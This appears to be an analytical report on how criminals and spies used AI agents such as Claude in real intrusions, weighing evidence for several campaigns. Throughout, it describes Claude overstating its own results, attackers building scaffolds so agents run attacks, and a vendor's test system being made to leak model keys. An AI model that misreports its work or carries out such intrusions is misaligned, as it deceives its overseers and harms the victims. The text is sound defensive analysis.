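Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the marks left by particular software. Murray, of the University of Melbourne, explains that organisations use these traces to find out whether the same attackers have targeted them. Without these traces, a victim unknown to Anthropic has no way to recognise the campaign. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing defences could already detect the techniques.

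Klein answered in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others. Graham later testified that the company had also notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Private sharing helps the recipients protect themselves, but it does not let anyone else check Anthropic's claims.

SC Media noted that after a major incident the security community usually looks for technical indicators, third-party confirmation and statements from government agencies, and that these can take time because victims must finish their own investigations first. Some later official references to the campaign depend on Anthropic's account, so they do not independently confirm it. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists the campaign and says that the group had a "likely China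 nexus", but nearly all of its citations are to Anthropic's own report. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) also relied on Anthropic's findings when it called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". At the hearing, one of the subcommittee chairmen went further than Anthropic had and described attacks with "little to no human interaction".

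Others doubted that Claude could have worked so well. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when everyone else has to struggle with them. But Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent measures Claude's share of the work, not how often it succeeded. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often failed, and the attackers had put a lot of effort into the scaffold that kept it on course.

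Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done as well. Ars Technica reports that many researchers compare AI with older hacking tools such as Metasploit, which made attackers' work easier without making attacks much more severe. The comparison is reasonable for scanning or testing passwords, but less convincing for deciding what to do next, which those tools mostly leave to the user. Judging how many of Claude's decisions were good would require the logs, which Anthropic has not published.

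Anthropic also had something to gain. A story in which Claude does the work of ten hackers advertises Claude's abilities, and the company's report recommends Claude for cyber defence. Graham used his testimony to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the company had to admit that spies had used its product for up to two weeks before it noticed.

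BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called the account "made up". It seems unlikely that Anthropic invented all of it, because the company says it informed the victims and the authorities, who could contradict it, and one of its senior staff repeated the main claims under oath. Anthropic could more plausibly have exaggerated Claude's role, because the victims could confirm the break-ins but not how much of the work Claude had done.

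### If the account is accurate

If Anthropic's account of the case is fully accurate, by autumn 2025 an AI agent could take part in every stage of a real intrusion after the choice of target and do most of the hands-on work. It could do this against large organisations and on several networks at once. The supply of skilled operators had been one of the main limits on attackers, and this group needed far fewer of them per target.

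That saving can matter even when the success rate is low. Suppose a team working by hand can attack only three organisations in a given period and gets into one of them. With agents it attacks 30 and gets into four, although its success rate falls from one in three to about one in eight. This example assumes that the team could not have attacked 30 organisations without AI. If GTG-1002 had enough staff to do so, Claude may have made the campaign cheaper without adding any victims. Anthropic has no record of how the group worked before it used Claude, so this case does not show whether Claude increased the number of victims.

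The campaign is also weak evidence of what less skilled attackers can do. Anthropic believes that less experienced groups could now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale, but GTG-1002 did so by building a scaffold, which Anthropic's own investigator considered the hardest part of the job. Once a scaffold exists, however, others can buy, copy or steal it. The attacks the NCSC described in autumn 2026 used common agent software made for security testing, so by then some attackers no longer had to build their own.

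Anthropic could uncover the campaign only because the group used a commercial model on Anthropic's servers. If the attackers had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company could have read their requests, and the victims' investigators might have attributed the break-ins to an unusually active human team.

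## The 2026 campaign against FortiGate firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, Russian-speaking attackers used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These firewalls, made by Fortinet, control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and often let employees connect to the network from outside. The main account of the campaign is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published that February by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS believes the attackers were one person or a small group with limited technical ability. GTG-1002 had money and skill before it used Claude, so the FortiGate campaign is a better guide to what AI does for people who have little of either.

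### How AWS found the attackers and judged their skill

During routine monitoring, AWS's researchers found a server that hosted attack software. The attackers had left their working files on the same server, where anyone could read them. The files included AI-written attack plans, victims' firewall settings and the source code of the attackers' tools.

AWS does not name the attackers. It calls them Russian-speaking because they kept extensive notes in Russian, and suspects a financial motive because they attacked indiscriminately and showed little sophistication. It knows of no link to a state-sponsored group.

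Unlike Anthropic in the Claude Code case, AWS had the attackers' own records, which cover what happened after the AI gave its answer. But the attackers also used AI to write reports on their operations, and Claude had often overstated its results in the 2025 campaign. A success reported in these records is therefore weak evidence that the attack worked. AWS describes some break-ins as confirmed but doesn't explain how it confirmed them.

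Some outside evidence supports the account. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that a machine at an address published by AWS was running an open-source AI platform for security testing and had communicated with FortiGate devices. This confirms that the attackers had AI attack software on their server, but it doesn't show how much of the work the software did.

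AWS rates the attackers' own skill as low to medium. They could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, but they could not get custom exploits to work, find out why an attack had failed or improvise. Their tools broke in unusual conditions, and the code had features that AWS considers typical of unedited AI output, such as comments that only repeat a function's name. Beginners also write such comments, so the AI-written plans are better evidence that the attackers used AI. So are the saved prompts described in CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, which summarises an independent researcher's study of an exposed server that appears to belong to the same campaign.

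Investigators learned so much because the attackers were careless. A more capable group using the same AI services would probably have protected its files, so cases discovered this way are likely to make AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are on average.

### Entry through exposed login pages

AWS saw no sign that the attackers exploited a flaw in FortiGate's software. They scanned the internet for firewalls whose administrator login page was open to outsiders and tried commonly reused passwords. This worked where the owner used a weak password and didn't require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

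A firewall is a valuable first foothold because its settings contain remote-access passwords and describe the network behind it. The attackers copied these settings, recovered passwords from them and used the passwords to connect to the internal network as an employee would.

### What the AI services did

The attackers used at least two commercial AI services. One was their main tool for planning, programming and general assistance, and they used the other when they needed help moving through a particular network. CyberInsider names DeepSeek and Claude among the models.

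The attackers had AI write step-by-step plans with a time estimate and an expected chance of success for each task. Some of the plans cited academic research on AI agents that carry out attacks, so the attackers were apparently following that research.

AI also wrote much of the attackers' software, including programs that sorted the stolen settings, extracted passwords, connected to victims' networks and displayed the results. AWS notes that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced team of developers.

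The attackers built a scaffold to manage many targets. It took each firewall's stolen settings, tried to connect to the network behind it and mapped whatever it could reach. A language model then analysed the map, ranked the targets and proposed the next steps. According to CyberInsider, the logs of one run list 2,516 targets in 106 countries. The software processed these targets, but many of the connections may have failed. Even if only 500 produced a usable map, a person spending 15 minutes on each would have needed about three working weeks to read them.

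Williams (2026) reports in *AI Autopsy* that the FortiGate attackers were using a publicly available AI attack tool in December 2025 and had replaced it with their own system within eight weeks. If AWS is right about their skill, AI had enabled mediocre programmers to build even the scaffold, which was the hardest part of the 2025 campaign by Anthropic's account. The attackers' other tools broke easily, so their scaffold was probably much less reliable than the one the spies built.

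The attackers also gave an AI agent permission to run some attack tools inside victims' networks without asking first, whereas GTG-1002's operators approved each major step. The permission appears in a settings file, which does not show how often the agent acted on it or how well it did.

### Failures against better-defended systems

Inside the networks, the attackers relied on well-known methods and free tools. They largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. In their notes, they recorded systems that were already patched, connections the owner had closed, and exploits that did not apply to the victim's version of the software. In their final assessment of one confirmed victim, they described its main systems as "well-protected". After such failures, they usually moved on to an easier victim.

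AWS concludes that the attackers' advantage lay in "AI-augmented efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill". The failed attempts support this. The AI services produced technically accurate commands, but when a network differed from the plan, the attackers could not work out what to change. Their habit of skipping difficult networks is weaker evidence, since a skilled criminal with hundreds of open networks to choose from might do the same.

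In one case, the attackers gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the machines they had failed to get into. An inexperienced intruder might ask an expert colleague the same kind of question. AWS does not report whether the answer helped.

These failures support part of the exploit claim. Coordination got the attackers into many networks, but it could not get them past software that had no known flaw, where a new exploit might have worked. Heelan's January experiment showed that some models could already write exploits under test conditions, but the FortiGate attackers evidently could not get the same help in live networks. They may have used weaker models, or lacked the knowledge to set up the task and recognise a useful result. A later model that needs less guidance could make up for that lack of knowledge, so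 the campaign is not a reliable guide to what equally unskilled attackers can do with the models released since.

### Devices entered and organisations harmed

The figure of 600 is the number of compromised firewalls, and one organisation can own several. AWS found groups of them that seemed to belong to a single large organisation or to a company that manages networks for others. The number of owners is therefore lower than the number of firewalls. However, a service provider's firewall may give access to its customers' networks, so organisations other than the owners may also have been at risk.

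Far less is known about serious harm. AWS reports that the attackers took control at "multiple" organisations of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages a company's accounts and permissions. In the confirmed cases, they copied the complete database of account credentials, which could let them impersonate almost anyone in the company. CyberInsider reports that one documented intrusion was at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region.

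Even these deeper intrusions are not clear evidence that AI gave the attackers expert help. In at least one, the most powerful administrator account had a password that was either weak or also stored in the firewall's settings, so the attackers may have benefited again from the kind of mistake that had let them in.

They also targeted backup servers, which AWS says may have been preparation for ransomware, though it reports no encryption or ransom demand. AWS gives the number of organisations only as "multiple", so it is impossible to calculate what share of the break-ins led to serious harm.

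### Whether the attackers needed AI to reach 600 firewalls

Ordinary password-guessing programs were changing single digits automatically long before language models existed, and a language model would be a slow and expensive substitute. Yet Rik Turner, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told Williams that AI is useful for guessing because it can change a single digit in a password much faster than before.

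FortiBleed, a larger campaign against the same product, had begun by February 2026 and provides a rough comparison. SC Media's *FortiBleed campaign steals 110M credentials from FortiGate targets* reports that the security company SOCRadar, which named the campaign, found working logins for 86,644 FortiGate devices, roughly 140 times AWS's figure. The operators used conventional scanners to find firewalls and a program that could try up to 25,000 logins in parallel. Root.cz's *FortiBleed* relays an estimate by Volodymyr Diachenko, who discovered the campaign, that the group tried about 1.16 billion username and password combinations on some 320,000 firewalls. That is about 3,600 attempts per firewall, which is repetitive work suited to fast, simple software.

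Root.cz also gives a lower count of 73,932 devices across 21,632 internet domains, or about 3.4 devices per domain. If the same ratio held in the campaign AWS reported, the 600 firewalls would belong to about 175 organisations. This estimate is rough because the two groups may have reached different kinds of victims and one organisation can own several domains.

FortiBleed shows that guessing passwords on this scale does not require a language model, but its operators did use AI elsewhere. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) links the campaign to the ransomware groups INC and Lynx and describes a leading member who used AI to write tools, run intrusions and search for vulnerabilities. He downloaded two login-checking programs from an AI service, so AI may have written some of the software that did the guessing, although such software runs without AI once it is written.

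Investigators disagree about how much AI did in the break-ins themselves. Help Net Security's *What the Fortibleed campaign means for organizations running FortiGate firewalls* (2026) reports findings by the security companies ZenoX and CloudSEK that an AI agent automated reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning and interaction with the firewalls' management pages. Arctic Wolf, another security company, analysed recovered tools and found "extensive automation" but no independent proof that AI made decisions. SOCRadar later obtained files from the leading member's own computer, so its evidence that he used AI is stronger. But a criminal who has AI write a tool or instructions may make all the decisions himself.

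SOCRadar also considers it highly likely that he used AI agents to find a zero-day in Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, and then exploited it. The company was still investigating in July 2026. If it is right, a group that got into firewalls with stolen and guessed passwords was also using AI to find new vulnerabilities in other software.

The two campaigns differ most clearly in staffing. SOCRadar counted more than 20 people in the INC and Lynx operation, including specialists in exploits and scripting, while the campaign AWS reported may have been the work of one person. With more people, FortiBleed also got further into its targets. SpyCloud found that its operators stole over 105 gigabytes of sensitive military data from a Turkish defence contractor. *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* (Greig, 2026) reports that the campaign was still running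 in October and that brokers were offering ransomware groups the access it had gained.

But the larger team could exploit only a small part of the access it had. SOCRadar found that the group's internal spreadsheet credited 12 ransomware deployments to the member mainly responsible for deploying ransomware. The spreadsheet may be incomplete, but the gap between 12 deployments and 86,000 firewalls suggests that the work after entry limited the group far more than the supply of logins did.

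### What password-guessing software could not do

Much of the work after a guessed password succeeds is still routine. Ordinary scripts can sort settings files, scan a network, test stolen passwords on other machines and search shared folders, and FortiBleed's operators used scripts for all of these tasks. AI helped the attackers AWS described by writing scripts they would have struggled to write themselves. Nick Harris, the security chief at the consultancy Assured, described the result to Williams as "standard automation via custom tooling" rather than an AI-generated attack. That seems right for this part of the work, although AI saves considerable effort for someone who cannot program well.

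Ordinary software is much less capable of interpreting an unfamiliar network and choosing what to try next. It can follow rules written in advance, such as attacking the richest company first, but it cannot answer a question about a particular victim. Only a language model or a knowledgeable person could have given the attackers that kind of advice. However, the evidence that AI helped is weakest for such advice, because the attackers often failed when they had to adapt it.

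AWS's claim that the campaign would previously have required a larger and more skilled team is therefore too broad. One competent person with existing password software could probably have broken into 600 poorly protected firewalls. Building the custom tools and examining hundreds of networks in under six weeks would have been much harder without AI or more people. The size of the gain from AI is uncertain because AWS has no record of what these attackers could do before they had it, and without it they might have bought or downloaded some of the tools.

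## What 832 banned accounts used AI for

The Claude Code and FortiGate campaigns show what AI did for two groups, but not whether other attackers use it the same way. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most had used Claude to write malware, and only 54 had used it for lateral movement. The researchers nevertheless conclude that "orchestration", which means having a model link the stages of an attack and carry them out, now separates high-risk attackers from the rest, rather than technical skill. The study is informative about what attackers asked for, but it provides little evidence about orchestration.

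### Sorting the activity into a catalogue of techniques

The study uses ATT&CK to classify what each account did. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, which MITRE (2026) describes as grounded in real-world observations. Tactics are an attacker's immediate goals, and techniques are ways to reach them. For example, lateral movement is a tactic, and logging in to a second machine through a remote-access service is one technique for it. Some tactics come before the break-in, such as "resource development", which means creating, buying or stealing the tools, accounts and servers that an attack will need.

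Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators identified the accounts. The company summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalogue. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques.

That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 techniques. An observation therefore seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once, so a single request and a month of work would count the same.

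Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which analysed an earlier version of the same data, explains that Anthropic counted accounts that had Claude either write code for a technique or carry it out, so an observation may involve no action in a victim's network. Someone who asks for a password-stealing program may produce several observations, because the program has to avoid detection, search the machine and send out what it finds. Guru and colleagues remark that a range of 16 techniques might have signalled a well-resourced operation five years ago. But investigators learned about the groups behind those older operations from attacks they had carried out, whereas some of the 16 techniques may be features of one program that nobody ever used.

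The sample leaves out attackers who used only other companies' models, ran an open model on their own computers or escaped Anthropic's notice. It also leaves out many accounts that Anthropic banned, because the study includes only those with enough detail to identify techniques, which probably favours people who used Claude at length. The study counts each account as one "actor", but a group can hold several accounts, so there may be fewer than 832 attackers.

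### Why the risk score adds its parts

Each account received a three-part score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat from the user, including how clear their malicious intent is, how skilled they seem and how they try to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for the model's contribution, meaning how far it could enable the harm and how the user reached it. Access through software that can act automatically earns more points than access through a chat window. The study calls the model's contribution "vulnerability", but the term doesn't refer to flaws in the victim's software. The last 30 points are for actual or potential consequences.

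Risk formulas usually multiply their parts, as the SaferAI model of expected damage does, because an attack with no chance of success causes no damage. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead because they want to know which accounts deserve attention. Suppose a criminal uses Claude to build working malware and Anthropic knows of no victim. The account might get 30 points for threat, 25 for the model's contribution and none for consequences. Multiplying these scores would give zero, but adding them gives 55, so the account still gets attention. Addition also flags an inexperienced user who has no malicious intent but accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit while experimenting.

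The study acknowledges that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account with 60 points is not twice as dangerous as one with 30, and a high score on one part can offset a low score on another. The score is a reasonable way to decide which accounts to investigate first, but it is a poor measure of uplift because it doesn't compare what the attacker achieved with what the same attacker could have done without AI.

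### Mostly malware, seldom lateral movement

| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools of any kind | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Developing malware | 67% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Guru and colleagues infer that attackers mainly use AI to prepare attacks and rarely use it to make decisions inside a victim's network. The figure for lateral movement supports this. The 56 percent figure for data collection seems to contradict it, since attackers collect data late in an attack, but much of that figure may come from malware designed to collect data.

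The 69 percent does not support the exploit claim, because malware, which does the attacker's work on a victim's machine, is not the same as an exploit. Medusa, for instance, has its own ransomware but apparently gets its exploits from others. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) lists developing exploits and developing malware as separate techniques within the broader category that 574 accounts used. Nearly all of those accounts wrote malware, but it is unclear whether many or few of them also wrote exploits.

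The 69 percent is also consistent with the coordination claim. The FortiGate attackers had AI write programs that sorted stolen settings and connected to victims' networks. These programs would presumably count as newly developed tools, even though their purpose was to process hundreds of targets.

The 6.5 percent figure for lateral movement is better read as a minimum, because it may be low for reasons other than a lack of interest. An attacker can ask Claude for a script and run it in the victim's network without consulting Claude again, or switch to another company's model at that stage, as the FortiGate attackers did. Lateral movement may also be harder to recognise, because a system administrator could make many of the same requests. And when Anthropic bans an account for writing malware, it never sees what the user would have asked for next.

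The accounts that did use Claude for lateral movement had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. No other technique predicted a high score nearly as well. A higher score makes sense because someone moving through a network has usually broken into it, while a person writing malware may never use it. The scoring method may also explain part of the difference. An intrusion in progress earns points for its consequences, and the study lists lateral movement among the activities with "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that weight feeds into an account's total, the high mean partly reflects Anthropic's own judgement that lateral movement is dangerous.

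Other findings about the riskiest accounts are based on very few cases. According to Verizon, fewer than 1 percent of the 793 accounts it analysed, or at most seven, were in the "high" or "critical" categories. Guru and colleagues report that remote-access services were among the techniques three to five times more common in the highest-risk group than in the whole sample, but fewer than 12 accounts in the study used AI for these services. One or two accounts more or less could change such a ratio considerably.

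### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

The share of accounts that scored at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the study period to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations.

The techniques changed much less. The median account used 16 in both halves, and the most common ones stayed largely the same. The study reports that use of AI to identify accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 percent and use for automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while tool development fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. All four changes fit a move from preparation towards live intrusions. But the study also counts code written for a technique, so the rise in data theft could mean that more people asked for programs that steal data, even if no more of them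 were inside a network.

Lateral movement is too rare to explain the whole rise in accounts at medium risk or higher. If each half of the year had about 416 accounts, the second half had roughly 94 more at that level than the first. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement all year, so even if all of them had appeared in the second half, they would account for little more than half of the increase.

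A modest increase in scores could have produced the jump, because many accounts must lie close to the boundary between low and medium risk. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, an average increase of six points would be enough. Either more dangerous attackers or changes at Anthropic could have caused such an increase. According to the study, better detection may have contributed. Part of the score also comes from Anthropic's safety classifiers, programs that flag harmful requests, so a more sensitive classifier could give the same behaviour more points. The score also rises with the model's ability to enable harm, and Anthropic released stronger models during the year. If those models raised the scores, the danger would have grown even if attackers had not changed how they used AI.

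The percentages also don't measure how many attackers there were. Guru and colleagues write that a growing number of attackers use AI. That is plausible, but a larger share of riskier accounts in a selected sample cannot show it.

### Whether orchestration has replaced skill

The main evidence against skill as a predictor is a weak correlation. Guru and colleagues removed the points for technical sophistication from each account's total score and compared them with the remaining points. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques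 on average and the most skilled about 20.

When the study left out the skill points, the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed. The ranking therefore depends little on the skill points, but this doesn't show that skill is unimportant in a real attack, because the score doesn't measure success.

The measured correlation may also be lower than the true one. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tools, but in a long session it can be hard to tell what the user knew from what the model supplied. Such grading errors weaken a correlation. If half the variation in each measure were error, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28. The sample may also contain too few experts, since highly skilled attackers are better able to avoid detection or run their own models. This would narrow the range of skill in the sample,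 which also tends to lower the correlation.

The study's evidence on orchestration comes mainly from GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's higher score to orchestration, which its scaffold made possible.

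This comparison shows convincingly that a count of techniques can miss what makes an attacker dangerous. But GTG-1002 differed from ordinary accounts in other ways. Anthropic believes a state sponsored it, and it broke into important organisations, which earns points for consequences. An account needs full marks on all three parts of the score to reach 100, so GTG-1002 presumably received top marks for skill as well. Since it was apparently outstanding in both skill and orchestration, its case cannot show which matters more.

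Another of the study's results is somewhat at odds with its conclusion. About 80 percent of the accounts used Claude Code, but their risk scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts that used only the chat window. This is surprising because the score gives extra points for tools that can act automatically. Guru and colleagues could reply that the scaffold around the model matters, not the product used to reach it. That may be true, and many people probably used Claude Code only to write programs. But the result means that access to an agent alone did not make an attacker high-risk, and that something else, possibly skill, determined what people did with it.

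A proper test would record how many stages the model linked for each account and how many decisions it made alone. It would then compare accounts of similar skill by an outcome that Anthropic did not define, such as the number of confirmed victims. The version of the catalogue used in the study had no entries for an AI agent that runs an entire attack, so it offered little help with this. MITRE has since revised the catalogue twice. In October 2026 it added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Later studies may therefore be able to count some of the behaviour that Guru and colleagues could only describe.

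Until someone makes such a comparison, it is a reasonable hypothesis, based on one case, that orchestration now separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. Anthropic also chose the scoring criteria and used its own model for part of the grading.

### Verizon's comparison with actual breaches

Verizon, the American telecommunications company, collects breach data from almost a hundred organisations, including investigators, insurers and police forces. Its 2026 study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon used this data to compare what attackers asked Claude for with how attackers got into real organisations. It relied on Anthropic's classification of the accounts, so its analysis does not independently confirm that classification.

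Phishing made up 44 percent of the initial-access techniques that attackers used AI for, and exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32 percent. In Verizon's breach data, however, the share of breaches that began with phishing stayed at 16 percent. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced criminals write better messages without fooling more employees. The stable share does not prove this, because successful phishing attacks could have increased along with all the others. But if AI gave phishing in particular a large advantage, its share would probably have risen.

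Over the same period, exploitation rose from 20 to 31 percent of breaches and became the most common way in. Verizon calls attackers' use of AI for exploitation "concerning" given this rise. The 32 percent, nearly 270 observations, is the most direct evidence in Anthropic's data that many attackers wanted help with exploits. It is far more than the number of accounts that used Claude for lateral movement. However, it includes attackers who used AI to run or adapt a published exploit, so we can't tell from it how many obtained a new one. The two datasets also overlap by only eight months, and phishing's share of breaches did not grow even though attackers used AI for phishing more often than for exploitation.

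Verizon then examined whether AI was leading attackers to unusual methods. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used it. The median was 55, and less than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique used by only one such program or tool, or by none. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning that AI automated and scaled up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect.

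This is evidence for the coordination claim, but weaker than it first appears. Anthropic matched all the activity to an existing catalogue, which had no category for an entirely new technique. More importantly, attackers can use a new exploit with a common technique. Breaking in through a public-facing application is a standard entry in ATT&CK, whether the attacker uses a ten-year-old vulnerability or a zero-day that AI has just found. Both would count as ordinary under Verizon's measure, so it can show that attackers mostly followed familiar methods, but not whether AI gave them better exploits.

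Verizon warned that its assessment might be obsolete by the time of publication because AI was improving so quickly. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), acknowledges that the data predate the latest models but also claims that attackers are using AI to cut the time to exploit known vulnerabilities from months to hours. Verizon's analysis of the Anthropic accounts did not measure time to exploit, so it supports the more cautious conclusion that many attackers were seeking AI's help with exploits.

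## AI agents in the theft and resale of access

Access brokers do much of the repetitive work of cybercrime, such as searching for passwords and testing them. If AI agents are good at linking routine tasks, they should be useful in this trade. In September 2026, Anthropic described several clusters of criminals who had used Claude for this kind of work. The company suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it. The clusters had their own tools and seemed to work separately, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation, which it calls GTG-50014. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so they show what criminals can do with AI agents rather than what they typically do.

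### From a leaked password to a ransom demand

The trade depends on credentials, anything a computer system accepts as proof of identity. They include passwords, as well as the keys and access tokens (strings of characters) that programs use to log in to other systems. Developers sometimes leave keys and tokens in published software by mistake, and anyone who finds one may be able to use it.

Other groups described in the same document used Claude to write exploits, but most of GTG-50014's intrusions began with credentials. The affiliates collected them mainly by searching public software and code, and also tricked employees into giving them access. They then checked which credentials worked and graded them by resale value. A criminal with thousands of tokens needs to do this because many may have expired or give access to nothing worth stealing.

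The affiliates used a working credential to enter a victim's systems and look for more credentials, including some that gave access to the victim's customers. They copied data out and stored it for reuse or sale. They also created new credentials, which kept working after the victim replaced the stolen ones. Finally, they sold access or data, stole money directly, or demanded payment for not publishing what they had taken. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting vulnerabilities to two companies the attacker was also extorting.

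In the Medusa operation, brokers and affiliates divide these stages. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates covered them all within one operation, so they could use access without waiting for a hand-off. Criminals had already cut many hand-offs to seconds through direct partnerships, without AI. Agents could remove the hand-off by letting a small group do both the broker's job and its own. But Anthropic does not compare the suspected affiliates' operations before and after they began using Claude, and it acknowledges that criminals were stealing data for extortion and reselling access before AI.

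### The search of 1.8 million apps

One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud computers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for credentials. The system sorted the working credentials into more than 100 types and sent them directly to a chat group. A second system collected access tokens for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Together, the two systems supplied the initial access for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this affiliate.

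The number of apps is weak evidence of uplift. Ordinary software can search a file for text that looks like a key, and the affiliate used an existing program made for that purpose. Security researchers have worked on the same scale. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* covers an investigation of 1.8 million apps in Google's store. The investigation found embedded credentials in most of the apps that advertised AI features.

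AI may still have helped to build the search system. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes a separate operation in which an attacker used Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, to fix, run and refine a system for collecting credentials. Once such a system works, it may need a model only when something breaks. The attacker's system stole credentials from servers with a known vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, so even a business based on stolen credentials can depend on exploits.

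### Two hundred customers through one supplier

AI's contribution is clearer after the break-in. Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into an online software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then obtained more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work.

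These figures combine the effect of AI with the effect of attacking a supplier, which can expose many customers at once with or without AI. The tokens came from a store of login sessions, which ordinary software can copy in bulk, so the rate of about one set per minute is weak evidence of how fast the agents worked. An attacker who has an organisation's tokens also has not necessarily entered its systems.

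Working out what the tokens give access to and which data is worth taking requires more interpretation. If that took one hour per organisation, 200 organisations would take one person five 40-hour weeks. Agents can examine several organisations at once, so they could save a lot of labour even if they are no faster than a person at any single one.

In another case, an attacker started with one developer's stolen token and had full control of the victim's cloud environment about three hours later. Gulf News presents such cases as "a dramatic acceleration in attack speed and scale", but Anthropic doesn't report how long earlier attacks by the same attackers, or on a similar victim, took. A skilled intruder with a powerful token might also have needed only a few hours without AI.

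The operators' lack of knowledge may matter more than their speed. Anthropic believes many of them did not understand the systems they were attacking. They gave Claude a general goal, such as using a credential, and let it examine the environment, write and run scripts, and keep trying until it succeeded. If Anthropic is right, Claude was now doing some of the adapting that the FortiGate attackers could not do, even with AI.

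The difference may be due to stronger models, but it may also be due to the victims' systems. Cloud services have published documentation, which a model can learn from, and a supplier's customers often have similar set-ups. An agent that has worked out how to take one customer's data may need few changes to take the next customer's. It might still fail on an old company network with undocumented machines that staff have added over twenty years.

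### One method against thirty AI companies

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic describes in the same document, is a clearer example of repetition. The group had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial technology companies. In one of those intrusions, it stole about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. It then turned to the AI industry and got an AI vendor's automated testing system to output its credentials, including keys to several companies' models.

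In a later campaign, the group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It found one method that worked and repeated it against the others with small changes. Working around the clock on one company at a time, it would have spent about three hours on each. Anthropic does not say how many of the companies the group got into.

Conventional software can try an identical attack on thousands of targets much faster than agents can. Agents are more useful when each target needs a slightly different version of the attack, which previously required a person to examine every target. Thirty targets is a small number for automated scanning but a large one for attacks that someone has to adapt.

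The group had also automated some of the checking that slowed the 2025 espionage campaign. In one workflow, agents looked for ways into a target, and the system tested whether each reported way in worked before adding it to the results. Such tests are easy to automate, so this part of the trade suits agents particularly well.

The group said it wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes without success. Attacking suppliers was still a sensible strategy. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* relays a Bloomberg report that an employee of a contractor helped a small group of outsiders reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The outsiders guessed the model's online location partly from information exposed in a breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handles data for AI developers.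 They reportedly used the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites.

### AI keys as merchandise and computing power

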